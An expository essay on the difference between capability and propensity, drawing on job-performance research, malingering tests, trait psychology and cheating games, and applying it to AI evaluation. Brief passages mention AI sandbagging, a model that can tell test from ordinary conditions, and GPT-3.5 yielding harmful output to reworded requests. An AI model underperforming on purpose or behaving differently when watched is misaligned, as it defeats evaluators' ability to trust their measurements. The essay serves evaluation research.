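# Capability and propensity in psychological testing, security and criminology, and what carries over to AI

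## What separates being able to do something from being disposed to do it?

Capability is what a person, group or system can do when it tries. Propensity is how likely it is to do something it can do, given the chance and the incentives. Psychological testing, personnel vetting, intelligence estimation, physical security, criminology and criminal law all make some version of this distinction, usually because someone has to decide whom to hire, trust with secrets, guard against or punish. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also test what their systems can do separately from what the systems tend to do.

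A bank clerk may be able to steal but not be disposed to. She knows how transfers work, which ones a supervisor reviews and how long it takes for missing money to be noticed, and she is alone with cash and customer accounts for part of most days. She therefore has both the skill and the access to steal. The money is still there because her propensity to steal is low, meaning that she is unlikely to take it even when she can.

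To steal through the bank's transfer system, a person needs capability, propensity and opportunity. Opportunity means the outside circumstances that allow an act: access, a target and the absence of anyone to prevent it. When the clerk is on holiday, she keeps her skill and any inclination to steal, but she has no access. A cleaner alone in the building at night has access and may be tempted, but cannot work the transfer system. In both cases the bank loses nothing, and its accounts look the same as they would if all its staff were honest.

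### The same three conditions in several fields

The clearest general statement of the triad comes from research on job performance. As Marin-Garcia and Martinez Tomas (2016), in *Deconstructing AMO framework*, tell the history, industrial psychologists had explained performance by selection and training, and therefore by ability, while social psychologists held that motivation was essential. In 1964 the psychologist Victor Vroom joined the two and treated performance as a function of ability multiplied by motivation. Everything in that formula lies inside the worker. Blumberg and Pringle (1982), in *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research*, argued that existing theory predicted individual performance weakly and inconsistently because it neglected the opportunity to perform. They proposed

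P = f(O × C × W)

where P is performance, O opportunity, C capacity and W willingness. Capacity covers knowledge, education, age and energy. Willingness covers motivation, job satisfaction, personality, values and expectations. Opportunity covers tools, materials, working conditions, procedures, time and the behaviour of the worker's leader. Capacity corresponds closely to capability. Willingness is a looser match for propensity, because it lists the causes of a tendency to act (values, say, or expectations) and not the tendency itself.

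The formula's main claim is that its factors multiply. Schermerhorn and McCarthy explain this with ones and zeros in *Enhancing Performance Capacity in the Workplace*. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, however high the others are. For example, a highly skilled and motivated surgeon can't perform surgery without an operating theatre.

Researchers on health behaviour reached the same three conditions by a different route. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) looked for the smallest set of factors that would account for whether a person does something. One source was a 1991 meeting at which American behavioural theorists agreed that a voluntary act requires the necessary skills, a strong intention and no environmental constraint that makes the act impossible. The other was criminal law, where they say proof of guilt requires means, opportunity and motive.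 That overstates the role of motive, which prosecutors often use as evidence but seldom have to prove. In marketing, Poiesz's *Triad model* multiplies motivation, capacity and opportunity to forecast behaviour.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it is close to a truth of logic that anyone who does something was able to do it, had the chance to do it and had at least some tendency to do it. How the three factors combine when all are present to some degree is an empirical question, and the evidence does not favour simple multiplication. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) pooled data from 40 to 55 samples, depending on the analysis, with between 8,507 and 11,283 people. If ability and motivation multiply, ability should matter more among more motivated workers, but mostly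 it did not. The additive effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in job performance that the two could explain, and their interaction accounted for about 9 percent. Where an interaction did appear, it did not consistently take the predicted form. Other researchers disputed the analysis, and the team replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*.

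Fewer studies have tested the effect of opportunity. *An Initial Test of a Theory of Individual Performance* reports a questionnaire study of 213 college students in which capacity and willingness interacted to predict grades, but opportunity had no significant effect. People already at college may differ too little in opportunity for its effect to appear.

A similar point probably reconciles the pooled data with the claim that performance is zero when any factor is zero. People who hold a job have some ability and some motivation, or they would not have kept it, so studies of employees contain few cases in which a factor is missing altogether. Within the ordinary range, more of one factor can make up for less of another, but it cannot make up for the complete absence of one. *Filling the Black-Box of HR* (van Rhee and Dul, 2018) interprets the original theory as saying that ability, motivation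 and opportunity are each necessary and together sufficient, so whichever one a worker lacks is the bottleneck. This interpretation is the useful one for a single act such as a theft, because a bank that removes the clerk's access can prevent the theft without knowing how honest she is.

The three factors also affect one another. Michie and colleagues define opportunity as everything outside the individual that makes a behaviour possible or prompts it, and in their model both opportunity and capability can alter motivation. An open cash drawer lets a clerk act on an existing wish to steal, and it may also create that wish. Her propensity to steal therefore varies with her situation, and any statement of it has to specify, at least roughly, the temptations and supervision under which it holds.

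### Why propensity is harder to measure

One success is enough to prove a capability. If witnesses see a bank clerk open the safe once without the combination, they know she can open it, unless she made a lucky guess.

A run of good behaviour cannot prove that someone would never misbehave. Suppose the clerk works 250 days, has a real opportunity to steal on each of them and takes nothing. If her probability of stealing on any one day were about 1.2 percent, she would still have about a one in twenty chance of a year without theft, so by the usual statistical standard her record cannot rule that figure out. Yet a clerk with that daily probability has a 95 percent chance of stealing at least once in the following year. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials cannot rule out a rate of up to roughly 3/*n*, a limit that shrinks with more trials but never reaches zero.

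Even this calculation overstates what a clean record shows, because it assumes that the days are alike. A clerk who is waiting for one large unsupervised transfer, or who would steal only if she fell badly into debt, has the same clean record for the year as a clerk who would never steal. More ordinary days do not help to tell them apart.

*In*capability is also hard to prove, because a person who fails at a task may have had a bad day or may not have been trying. Testers of ability can address this by announcing the test, explaining the scoring and rewarding success, since most people will then do their best. But announcing a test of propensity spoils it. A clerk who knows that her manager left a banknote on the counter as a test will hand it in, even if she would otherwise have kept it.

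A disposition is also easier to fake than an ability. An applicant who wants to seem good at arithmetic has to get the sums right, which takes either the ability or a way to cheat. But a dishonest applicant can seem honest just by behaving honestly, or giving honest-sounding answers, until the test is over. The people with the most reason to do this are the ones the tester most wants to find.

Some of the most informative tests are too dangerous or unethical to run. A government won't give real secrets to a suspected spy to see whether the suspect passes them on. Similarly, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that an AI system may never show a given behaviour under any ethical test.

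### The same distinction in tests of AI systems

A capability evaluation of an AI system measures whether the system can do something, such as find a software flaw, and a propensity evaluation measures whether it tends to do something, such as deceive a user when deception would help with its task. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, traces the term "propensity evaluation" to October 2023 and quotes an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. The language model GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content but produced it when users found wordings that got round the refusal, so it had the capability but, in ordinary use, a propensity not to exercise it. Testing people poses a similar problem of inference, because the tester sees behaviour under test conditions and wants to know about behaviour elsewhere, and the test-taker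 may be able to tell the two settings apart. The fields that study people have worked on this problem for far longer, often with records of what their subjects went on to do.

Psychologists and lawyers often use "disposition" to mean what someone tends to do, but Voudouris and colleagues use it for both capabilities and propensities. From here on, we therefore use "propensity" for what a person or AI system tends to do.

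### The statistics of prediction

Researchers who study propensity report their results in a few statistical terms. Suppose a bank gives its new clerks an honesty test and later learns which of them stole.

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect positive one). In psychology, a *validity coefficient* is the correlation between a test score and the later behaviour the test is meant to predict. Its square is the share of the variation in behaviour that the score accounts for.

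Validity coefficients in this literature are lower than newcomers tend to expect. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) pooled this century's studies of general cognitive ability, one of the field's best-known predictors. They found a mean observed correlation with job performance of .16 across 153 samples and 40,740 people, which means that cognitive ability accounted for under 3 percent of the variation in performance. A correlation this small is little help in predicting how any one applicant will perform, but it can still be useful to an employer who makes thousands of decisions.

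*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is, meaning whether the same person gets about the same score on a second occasion or from a second rater. It usually runs from 0 to 1. Random error in either the test or the record of behaviour moves the observed correlation towards zero. To estimate what a study would have found with an error-free measure, researchers often divide the correlation by the square root of the reliability. The corrected figure is always higher than the observed one, so it matters which one an author quotes. This correction does not solve the problem of dishonesty. The bank's record lists only the thefts it detected, so clerks who steal skilfully are recorded as honest.

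Many decisions are yes or no, so the bank has to choose a cut-off score and flag everyone above it (assuming a high score means a high risk). *Sensitivity* is the share of future thieves that the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of clerks who never steal that it does not flag. An honest clerk who scores above the cut-off is a *false positive*. Lowering the cut-off on a given test raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test flags more thieves and more honest clerks.

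The *area under the curve*, or AUC, measures how well a test separates offenders from non-offenders without requiring a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores above a randomly chosen non-offender. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every offender scores above every non-offender.

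None of these last three figures depends directly on how common the offence is. That is the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the property or does the act in question, and it largely decides what a flag is worth. The manager with a flagged clerk in front of her wants to know the *positive predictive value*, or PPV, which is the share of flagged people whom the test has flagged correctly:

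PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all clerks who steal and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who don't steal but are flagged anyway. When thieves are rare, 1 − base rate is close to 1, so the false positive rate (1 − specificity) applies to almost the entire staff. Even a low rate can then produce many times more false positives than there are thieves, although the sensitivity, specificity and AUC all look good. Espionage, assassination and mass violence have far lower base rates than theft from a till, so this problem is worst for the tests governments would pay the most for.

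## How well does a person's best performance predict their ordinary performance?

Psychologists have measured what people can do and what they ordinarily do on the same task, so we can check how well one predicts the other. The psychologist Lee Cronbach drew the distinction in a 1949 textbook. He divided tests into tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people do at their best, and tests of typical performance, which according to his 1960 edition investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, quote that line and his example of an employee's courtesy. An applicant who is polite at an interview has shown that she can be polite, but her employer needs to know whether she will be polite in her daily work.

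In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied Cronbach's distinction between types of tests to job performance, so that one worker has both a maximum and a typical performance at the same job. In their account, a worker performs at her maximum when she knows she is being evaluated, has accepted an instruction (spoken or implied) to do her best, and works for a short enough period to keep her mind on the task. Her typical performance is her average over a long period in which she is hardly aware of any evaluation and nobody has told her to make a special effort. Most real situations fall somewhere between the two. Sackett later described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand, which excludes luck. If a basketball player usually makes seven out of ten free throws when he concentrates, his maximum is seven, even if he once makes ten in a row.

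The three conditions matter because each keeps one part of motivation high. Work psychologists often divide motivation into three choices: whether to work on a task, how hard to work, and how long to keep it up. A worker under observation can't easily do something else without risking trouble. She commits to working hard when she accepts the instruction to do her best, and a short test requires little persistence. If everyone tries about equally hard, differences between their scores should come mainly from ability. Over an ordinary month, workers are free to make all three choices, so their typical performance should depend on motivation as well as ability.

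### The supermarket cashiers

Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared typical and maximum performance among cashiers from 12 supermarket chains, in samples of 635 and 735 people that covered both new and established staff. They measured typical performance over four weeks of daily work at the till. Speed was the rate at which a cashier processed items, and accuracy was based on the number of voids, which are entries the cashier had to cancel. They measured maximum performance with a job sample test, in which cashiers processed items under timed observation.

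The two kinds of performance were only weakly related. *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010), a thesis that reviews the study, reports correlations of .14 and .32 for speed in the two samples, and .11 and .17 for accuracy. Even at the highest correlation, test speed accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in everyday speed. If both speeds follow a normal distribution, a cashier with an above-average test speed has roughly a 60 percent chance of above-average everyday speed at a correlation of .32, and about 55 percent at .14, compared with 50 percent if the two speeds were unrelated. Random error can't explain much of the weakness of these correlations, because both measures were highly reliable.

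### What changes when someone is watching

The cashier study showed that maximum and typical performance can diverge, but not why, because nobody had recorded how hard the cashiers were trying. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, recorded effort directly. They asked student volunteers to imagine working for a computer hardware retailer and to look up competitors' prices in two online catalogues. The researchers had blocked the catalogues' quick-search functions, so finding each price took a lot of clicking and close attention to product names that differed by a letter or two. The students worked alone for most of an hour and a half, on computers with games and open internet access. Eight of the 150 gave up because they found the task too strenuous or too boring, and the researchers lost the data of four more to technical faults, leaving 138.

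After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back into the room and watched for five minutes, telling any students who asked that this was just to check how they were doing. This visit was the maximum-performance period, and the stretches before and after it were the typical-performance periods. Software logged every action, so Klehe and Anderson could calculate how much of the time each student spent on the task and how efficiently they searched. An efficient searcher would, for example, look up a product in the second catalogue straight after finding it in the first. A short multiple-choice test had already measured what the students knew about hardware and online catalogues.

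| | First typical period | Maximum period | Second typical period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with time on task | .59 | .41 | .55 |
| Correlation of performance with clicks per minute | .41 | .21 | .44 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | .33 | .50 | .25 |
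| Correlation of performance with search efficiency | .45 | .60 | .40 |

These results largely fit the theory. Under observation, the students worked harder and found between a quarter and a third more prices per minute. The measures of effort predicted performance less well than before, while knowledge and search efficiency predicted it better.

Performance in the maximum period correlated .65 with performance in the first typical period and .49 with performance in the second. The two typical periods correlated .73, even though they were further apart in time, so the experimenter's visit changed who did well. All three correlations are far higher than the cashiers', which is not surprising, since the students did one narrow task in one sitting, whereas the cashiers' everyday figures covered four weeks of shifts.

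A person sitting quietly in the room was enough to produce the effect. This makes it awkward to rely on supervisors to judge ordinary work, because they mostly see people who know they are there. Klehe and Anderson point out that in the 1988 study, supervisors' ratings of cashiers tracked the cashiers' maximum speed and accuracy more closely than their typical levels. An employer who checks a selection test against such ratings may therefore be comparing one measure of maximum performance with another.

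### Evidence from longer periods

Comparing five minutes with an hour and a half only loosely reflects the contrast between a test and a working life. Klehe and Latham compared longer periods in a study of 167 students on a Canadian business degree, whose fellow students rated them anonymously on 13 kinds of teamwork, such as coordinating upcoming tasks with the group. The measure of typical performance was ratings by members of each student's study group, covering a four-month term. Nobody knew during the term that these ratings were coming. The measure of maximum performance was ratings by different peers on a five-day project that counted for a quarter of a course grade. The instructor had announced that peer ratings of teamwork would form part of the mark.

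The two ratings correlated .34. Before either rating, the researchers had tested the students' knowledge of teamwork and their practical judgement about study situations, and had interviewed 79 of them about choices they had made in past team dilemmas and would make in future ones. Knowledge correlated .40 with maximum performance and .32 with typical. The interview answers correlated more strongly with typical performance than with maximum. The correlations were .41 and .25 for stated intentions, and .34 and .11 for past choices. In the researchers' statistical model, ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. Asking people what they did or would do can evidently give some information about propensity that a test of ability misses. But these interviews had no consequences for the students, so they had little reason to inflate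 their answers, as job applicants may do on an honesty questionnaire.

The two conditions in this study differed only mildly. Students averaged 3.16 for the project and 2.90 for the term on a 0-to-4 scale of how aware of evaluation, how focused and how hard-working they had been. They were ambitious, and their grades mattered all year. A sharper contrast between the conditions might have made the two kinds of performance differ more.

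The meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012) estimated the correlation at .42 after statistical correction. By this estimate, maximum performance accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in typical performance, and someone whose best is above average has about a 64 percent chance of being above average day to day. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. Three timing-related factors made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the length of the observation period may matter less than the original definition implies.

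In the same meta-analysis, ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance, as the theory predicts. So was openness to experience, a personality trait. Individual studies mostly agree about ability. Witt and Spitzmüller, in *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), found that general mental ability was related to the maximum performance of 96 programmers and 181 bank vault staff but not to their typical performance. Klehe and Latham object that this study did not measure the same thing under both conditions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. In a 1993 follow-up with supermarket cashiers, ability was also more strongly related to maximum performance, though Klehe and Anderson describe the difference as slight. In the pooled data of Van Iddekinge and colleagues, ability mattered more than motivation in training courses and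 laboratory tasks, while the two mattered about equally on the job. Trainees and laboratory volunteers usually know they are being assessed, so this pattern probably has the same cause as ability's stronger relation to maximum performance.

Several psychologists have suggested that employers predict job performance poorly partly because they select people on their maximum performance but want good typical performance. This may be one reason why the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance is as low as .16 in recent studies. It is unlikely to be the main reason in studies that measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, because those ratings seem to reflect maximum performance more than typical performance.

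### Does motivation explain the whole gap?

Students in Klehe and Anderson's experiment searched less efficiently under observation than in the second typical period, scoring 1.20 against 1.37 on the researchers' index. This complicates the simplest version of the theory, in which a worker brings the same skills to both situations and only her effort changes. Differences in search efficiency also helped explain performance in that second period, even after the researchers allowed for differences in effort. The experimenter's presence may have distracted the students or made them anxious. In a separate experiment by Klehe, Anderson and Edwin Hoefnagels, maximum-performance conditions raised anxiety, which lowered performance.

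Observation also didn't make everyone try equally hard. Average time on task rose to 82 percent when the experimenter was watching, but it varied between students at least as much as in the typical periods. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points in the maximum period, against 24 and 21 in the typical ones. Time on task was still among the best predictors of performance under observation. Klehe and Anderson conclude that it may be difficult to measure maximum performance in a way that reflects ability alone.

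Klehe and Latham also tested a related prediction, that scores should vary less when everyone is highly motivated. The variance of their students' ratings was .20 in the maximum condition and .23 in the typical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and some earlier studies had found more variance in the maximum condition. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because if extra effort helps skilled people more than unskilled ones, making everyone work hard will spread the scores out.

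A correlation of .42 also doesn't show that a poor maximum performance is more informative than a good one. A cashier who can't scan 20 items a minute when she is trying won't average 20 over a month, but a cashier who can may still average fewer. Anxiety makes a poor result less conclusive, since a nervous cashier may do better alone than under observation. If the person taking the test wants to do badly, a poor result doesn't rule out a good typical performance at all.

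### People who underperform on purpose

Malingering means feigning or exaggerating a problem, such as forgetfulness, for external gain. A person may want compensation for a head injury, a finding that they are unfit for trial, or release from conscription. (Testers of AI systems call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*.) Malingering is a serious problem for neuropsychologists because they assess the effects of brain injury and disease largely through tests of memory, attention and reasoning that rely on the patient trying.

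Performance validity tests check that assumption. They look like hard memory tests but are easy enough that most people with real brain injuries do well on them. In the widely used Test of Memory Malingering, the examiner shows the patient 50 simple drawings, then 50 pairs of drawings, and asks which one in each pair the patient saw before. The examiner says whether each answer is right, then repeats the whole procedure. Recognising a familiar picture is much easier than recalling it unaided, and many patients with poor memories get nearly everything right on the second round. A malingerer who doesn't know this has to guess how badly a real patient would do, and often scores too low. Examiners usually treat fewer than 45 correct answers on the second round as a warning sign.

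Some malingerers do so badly that no comparison with real patients is necessary. A person with no memory of the drawings at all would have to guess, and would get about 25 of the 50 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is

P(X ≤ 15) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003

where C(50,*k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 50 items right. About one guesser in 300 would score that low. The likelier explanation is that the patient recognised the right drawings and avoided them, which takes a working memory of what they were. In this way a score far below chance is evidence of the very capability that the patient claims to have lost.

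The figure of 0.003 is the probability that a patient who was guessing would score this low, not the probability that this patient was guessing. An examiner who gives enough of these tests will eventually see someone score this low by guessing. An examiner also can't tell from the score why someone chose wrong answers. A patient who misunderstood the instructions and pointed to the *new* drawing each time would score far below chance without meaning to deceive anyone.

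The main weakness of the below-chance rule is that it catches only clumsy malingerers. Someone who remembers every drawing but answers by tossing a coin will score around 25, like a person with no memory. Even a malingerer who gets each item wrong 60 percent of the time has only about a one in ten chance of scoring 15 or lower. The cut-off of 45 catches many more malingerers but also produces false positives, particularly among patients with dementia or severe intellectual disability who really can't do the task.

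How much to trust a failed validity test depends on how common malingering is among the people taking it. Suppose that a test catches 60 percent of malingerers and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest patients. In a clinic where one patient in ten is malingering, only 40 percent of the patients it flags will be malingerers. If four in ten are malingering, as might be the case among people suing for damages, that figure rises to 80 percent.

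Both rules miss the malingerer who knows how the tests work. A claimant who has read about the drawings, or whose lawyer has described them, can answer those items honestly and fake forgetting in the rest of the examination. Examiners therefore use several validity tests, spread them through the session, and also look for signs of low effort in the ordinary tests. This makes selective underperformance harder to keep up, but someone who malingers consistently and moderately can still go undetected.

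When a patient fails a validity test, their other scores probably understate their memory by an unknown amount, so the examiner can't use those scores to judge how good it is. The patient may have a real injury and be exaggerating its effects. To estimate the underlying ability, the examiner needs evidence from outside the test, such as school and work records or how the patient manages at home.

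## Is an honest person honest in every situation?

A manager who has seen a clerk handle cash honestly may conclude that she also tells the truth on her expense claims. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this kind of inference on about 11,000 American schoolchildren, most aged 8 to 16. Their five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University, was called the Character Education Inquiry. They gave the children chances to cheat, lie and steal when it looked as if they wouldn't be caught, and secretly recorded who did. They published the results in three volumes from 1928 to 1930.

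To measure cheating in class, the researchers collected pupils' test papers, copied the answers, and handed the originals back with a key so that the pupils could mark their own work. They then compared each paper with its copy to see which answers the pupil had changed. Another test required children to write inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score meant the child had peeped. In athletic contests, an experimenter noted how hard each child could squeeze a grip meter, then let the child try again alone and report the result. To measure stealing, the researchers handed out boxes of puzzles that also contained a dime, and secretly recorded which child had which box. They measured lying partly by asking the children later whether they had cheated.

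Hartshorne and May found that a child's honesty in one situation poorly predicted the child's honesty in another. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) puts the correlation between any two situations at about .20, so behaviour in one accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the other. Children were much more consistent when the temptation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key in March correlated .79 with copying from the key to a similar test in October. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation" (quoted by the philosopher John Doris in *Character and Consistency*, 2002).

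Other psychologists found more unity in the same data. Maller, in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, used Charles Spearman's test for a common factor. If one factor explains all the correlations among four measures, then r₁₂ × r₃₄ should equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between measures 1 and 2, and so on. Maller found a common factor, which he interpreted as readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the most reliable of the honesty tests and found that a general component accounted for a little more than a third of the variation. He concluded that children bring a general tendency towards honesty to each temptation, but agreed with Hartshorne and May that they cannot be divided into honest and dishonest groups.

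Burton's result is compatible with the low correlations, because six tests that correlate only .25 with one another will produce a general component that accounts for 37.5 percent of their variation. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether such a weak tendency should be called a trait than about how the children had behaved.

### Mischel's challenge

Walter Mischel extended the argument from honesty to personality in general. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he reviewed research on many traits and observed that scores on personality questionnaires seldom correlated above about .30 with what people did. A correlation of .30 means that the score accounts for 9 percent of the variation in behaviour. Mischel called the usual conception of broad traits "untenable" because it implied that people behave consistently across situations, and researchers had not found that consistency.

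The argument depends on Doris's distinction between stability and consistency. A person's behaviour is stable if it stays the same when similar situations recur, and consistent if it stays the same across situations that differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates this with temperance. Someone who always eats moderately in restaurants shows stability, but a temperate person should also be moderate at home, at airports and when drinking. Mischel's supporters, who became known as situationists, mostly accepted stability, but they doubted consistency. The schoolchildren who copied in both March and October but behaved differently on other tests fitted their view.

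Situationists also pointed to experiments in which changing the circumstances changed what most people did. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, 65 percent of participants obeyed instructions to increase what they believed were electric shocks to the highest level, despite the victim's screams.

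In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer tested some psychologists' assumption that if traits explained 9 percent of behaviour, situations must explain most of the rest. They converted the effects in several famous experiments, including Milgram's, into correlations. Most came out at around .40, not far above the ceiling Mischel had put on traits. A later survey of a century of social psychology, by Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota (2003), found an average effect of .21.

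These comparisons showed that .30 is an ordinary effect size in psychology, but they can't settle whether the person or the situation matters more. The size of a situational effect depends on how different the experimenter makes the conditions. If the groups were equal in size, 70 percent against 7 percent corresponds to a correlation of about .65, and more similar conditions would have produced a smaller one. The correlation for a trait also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Strong situational effects can coexist with strong traits. If a bank switched off its cameras, every clerk might become more likely to steal, but the most honest clerks might still be the least likely to do it.

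### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 and 1980 that psychologists had underestimated traits by testing them against single acts, which are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition. How honestly a clerk behaves on one afternoon depends partly on her mood, how busy she is and who is nearby. These influences tend to cancel out over many afternoons. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* compares this to measuring a distance by laying metre sticks end to end, with some placed too close together and others too far apart.

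How much averaging helps follows from a short calculation. Suppose that any two acts by the same person correlate *r*, and score each act so that its variance is 1. The sum of *n* acts then has a variance of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*, and the sums of two separate sets of *n* acts have a covariance of *n*²*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

Correlation between two averages = *nr* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

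One new act has a variance of 1 and a covariance of *nr* with the sum of the earlier acts, so:

Correlation between an average and one new act = *r*√*n* ÷ √[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With Hartshorne and May's figure of .20 for *r*, the two formulas give very different results.

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
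| 9 | .69 | .37 |
| 25 | .86 | .42 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .45 |

The average of nine acts correlates .69 with the average of nine others, which is high for this literature. But it correlates only .37 with the next act, and observing more acts improves that prediction little. Even knowing a person's true average would explain only 20 percent of the variation in a single act. So Mischel was right that traits predict single acts poorly, and Epstein was right that they can predict averages well.

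The Character Education Inquiry's own data show the benefit of averaging. In 1983, Philippe Rushton and colleagues pointed out that its five tests of helpfulness correlated only about .20 with one another, but their combined score correlated .61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

The decision determines which column of the table matters. A shop that wants to reduce its total losses over a year needs to predict average behavior, so a modest trait measure may serve it well. A government deciding whether to trust an official with one very damaging secret needs to predict a single act. Its prediction will be less accurate than the table suggests, because the formula assumes that the new act correlates with the old ones as strongly as they correlate with one another. If keeping the secret correlates only .05 with each everyday act of honesty, the average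 of nine such acts would correlate .09 with it, and the average of an unlimited number would correlate only .11. The true correlation can't be estimated from Hartshorne and May's studies, because no child in them faced a temptation that large.

### Patterns within one person's behaviour

Epstein also warned that inappropriate averaging loses information. Mischel based a new theory on the information lost this way. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer camp, where observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of more than 150 hours and noted what had prompted it. Two children who were equally aggressive overall could be aggressive in different situations. One might lash out when other children teased him but not when an adult warned him, and the other might do the reverse. Many of these patterns persisted over the summer, most clearly for verbal aggression.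 In 1995 Mischel and Shoda proposed that personality consists largely of such if-then patterns, which come from how a person interprets each kind of situation.

An if-then pattern can predict a single act better than the person's average behavior can, if someone has seen the person in that kind of situation before. Over several years, an employer may learn that a clerk pads her expenses but never steals from the till. The employer would still not know how she would respond to a threat she has never faced.

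William Fleeson kept the averages but also measured the variation around them. In studies he began publishing in 2001, people recorded several times a day how talkative, hard-working or friendly they were being. Over a couple of weeks, most people used nearly the whole range of each scale, so a typical introvert was sometimes as outgoing as a typical extravert. Yet people's averages in one week correlated highly with their averages in another, often at about .90. On this view, a trait is a distribution of momentary states, and people differ in where the distribution is centred. A person who is very honest on average may therefore still have some dishonest moments. Someone guarding against a single disastrous act needs to know how extreme those moments get, which the average does not measure.

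### What psychologists now agree on

Few psychologists still defend the strongest situationist claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most accept that a person's average behaviour is stable, that people differ reliably from one another, and that any one act depends heavily on circumstances. *Moral Character* extends this to moral behaviour and concludes that radical scepticism about moral traits "is not well supported". It cites Meindl and colleagues (2015), who tracked college students for nine days. The students' reports of their own honesty, compassion and fairness at one point in a day correlated between .35 and .74 with their reports later that day. Their averages from the two halves of the study correlated between .66 and .97.

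Self-reports may exaggerate consistency, because someone who thinks of herself as honest may describe her behaviour each day as honest. Bollich and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by having coders check recorded snippets of everyday speech for behaviour such as gratitude, blame and condescension. They also found sizeable correlations over time, all above .47.

Neither study answers Doris's main objection, that regular behaviour may come from regular circumstances. Most people spend their weeks in much the same places with much the same people, so a student who is fair on Monday and again on Thursday may have faced the same undemanding situation twice. Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, such as honesty in a particular kind of situation, but doubts that most people's honesty holds up under unfamiliar pressure. His opponents in philosophy often reply that true virtue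 has always been rare. That may be an adequate defence of Aristotle's ethics, but philosophers who make it can no longer predict that an ordinary person who is honest in one setting will be honest in another.

### Honesty questionnaires and cheating games

Personality researchers now measure the general tendency towards honesty as a trait called Honesty-Humility, one of six dimensions in the HEXACO model. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* lists its four facets as sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. High scorers tend to treat others fairly even when they could exploit them without retaliation. People usually rate themselves on the questionnaires that measure the trait, as they do on the integrity tests some employers give applicants.

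Researchers often check the scores against behaviour by using cheating games. In a typical game, a participant tosses a coin in private and collects a payment for reporting heads. If 70 percent of a large group report heads when about 50 percent should have tossed it, about 40 percent of those who tossed tails must have lied. The experimenter can't tell which ones. This limit, which *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* acknowledges, applies to any game that infers cheating from the odds. Such games can still show whether the excess of winning reports is larger among people with low Honesty-Humility scores.

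People who score high on honesty are generally honest across situations, but not always. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* cites six studies with different tasks and incentives in which people with higher scores cheated less. It also cites a large reanalysis of earlier data that described the relationship as medium to large, which in psychology usually means a correlation of roughly .30 to .50, at or above Mischel's ceiling. However, in some of the experiments in *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, people with high scores misreported outcomes so that another participant would get an equal share, although this result did not fully replicate.

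Comparing a person's honesty across tasks requires games that show which individuals cheat. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, used three such games with 63 students, most of whom were studying sport. The students earned a few cents for each pair of pictures in which they claimed to see a difference, each ball they claimed to have thrown into a bucket, and each second they claimed to have held a chin-up. False claims could be detected because 40 of the 80 picture pairs had no difference and a hidden camera filmed the other two tasks. In each task, between 49 and 59 percent of the students overclaimed. Eight students were honest throughout, 28 overclaimed in one task, 17 in two and 10 in all three.

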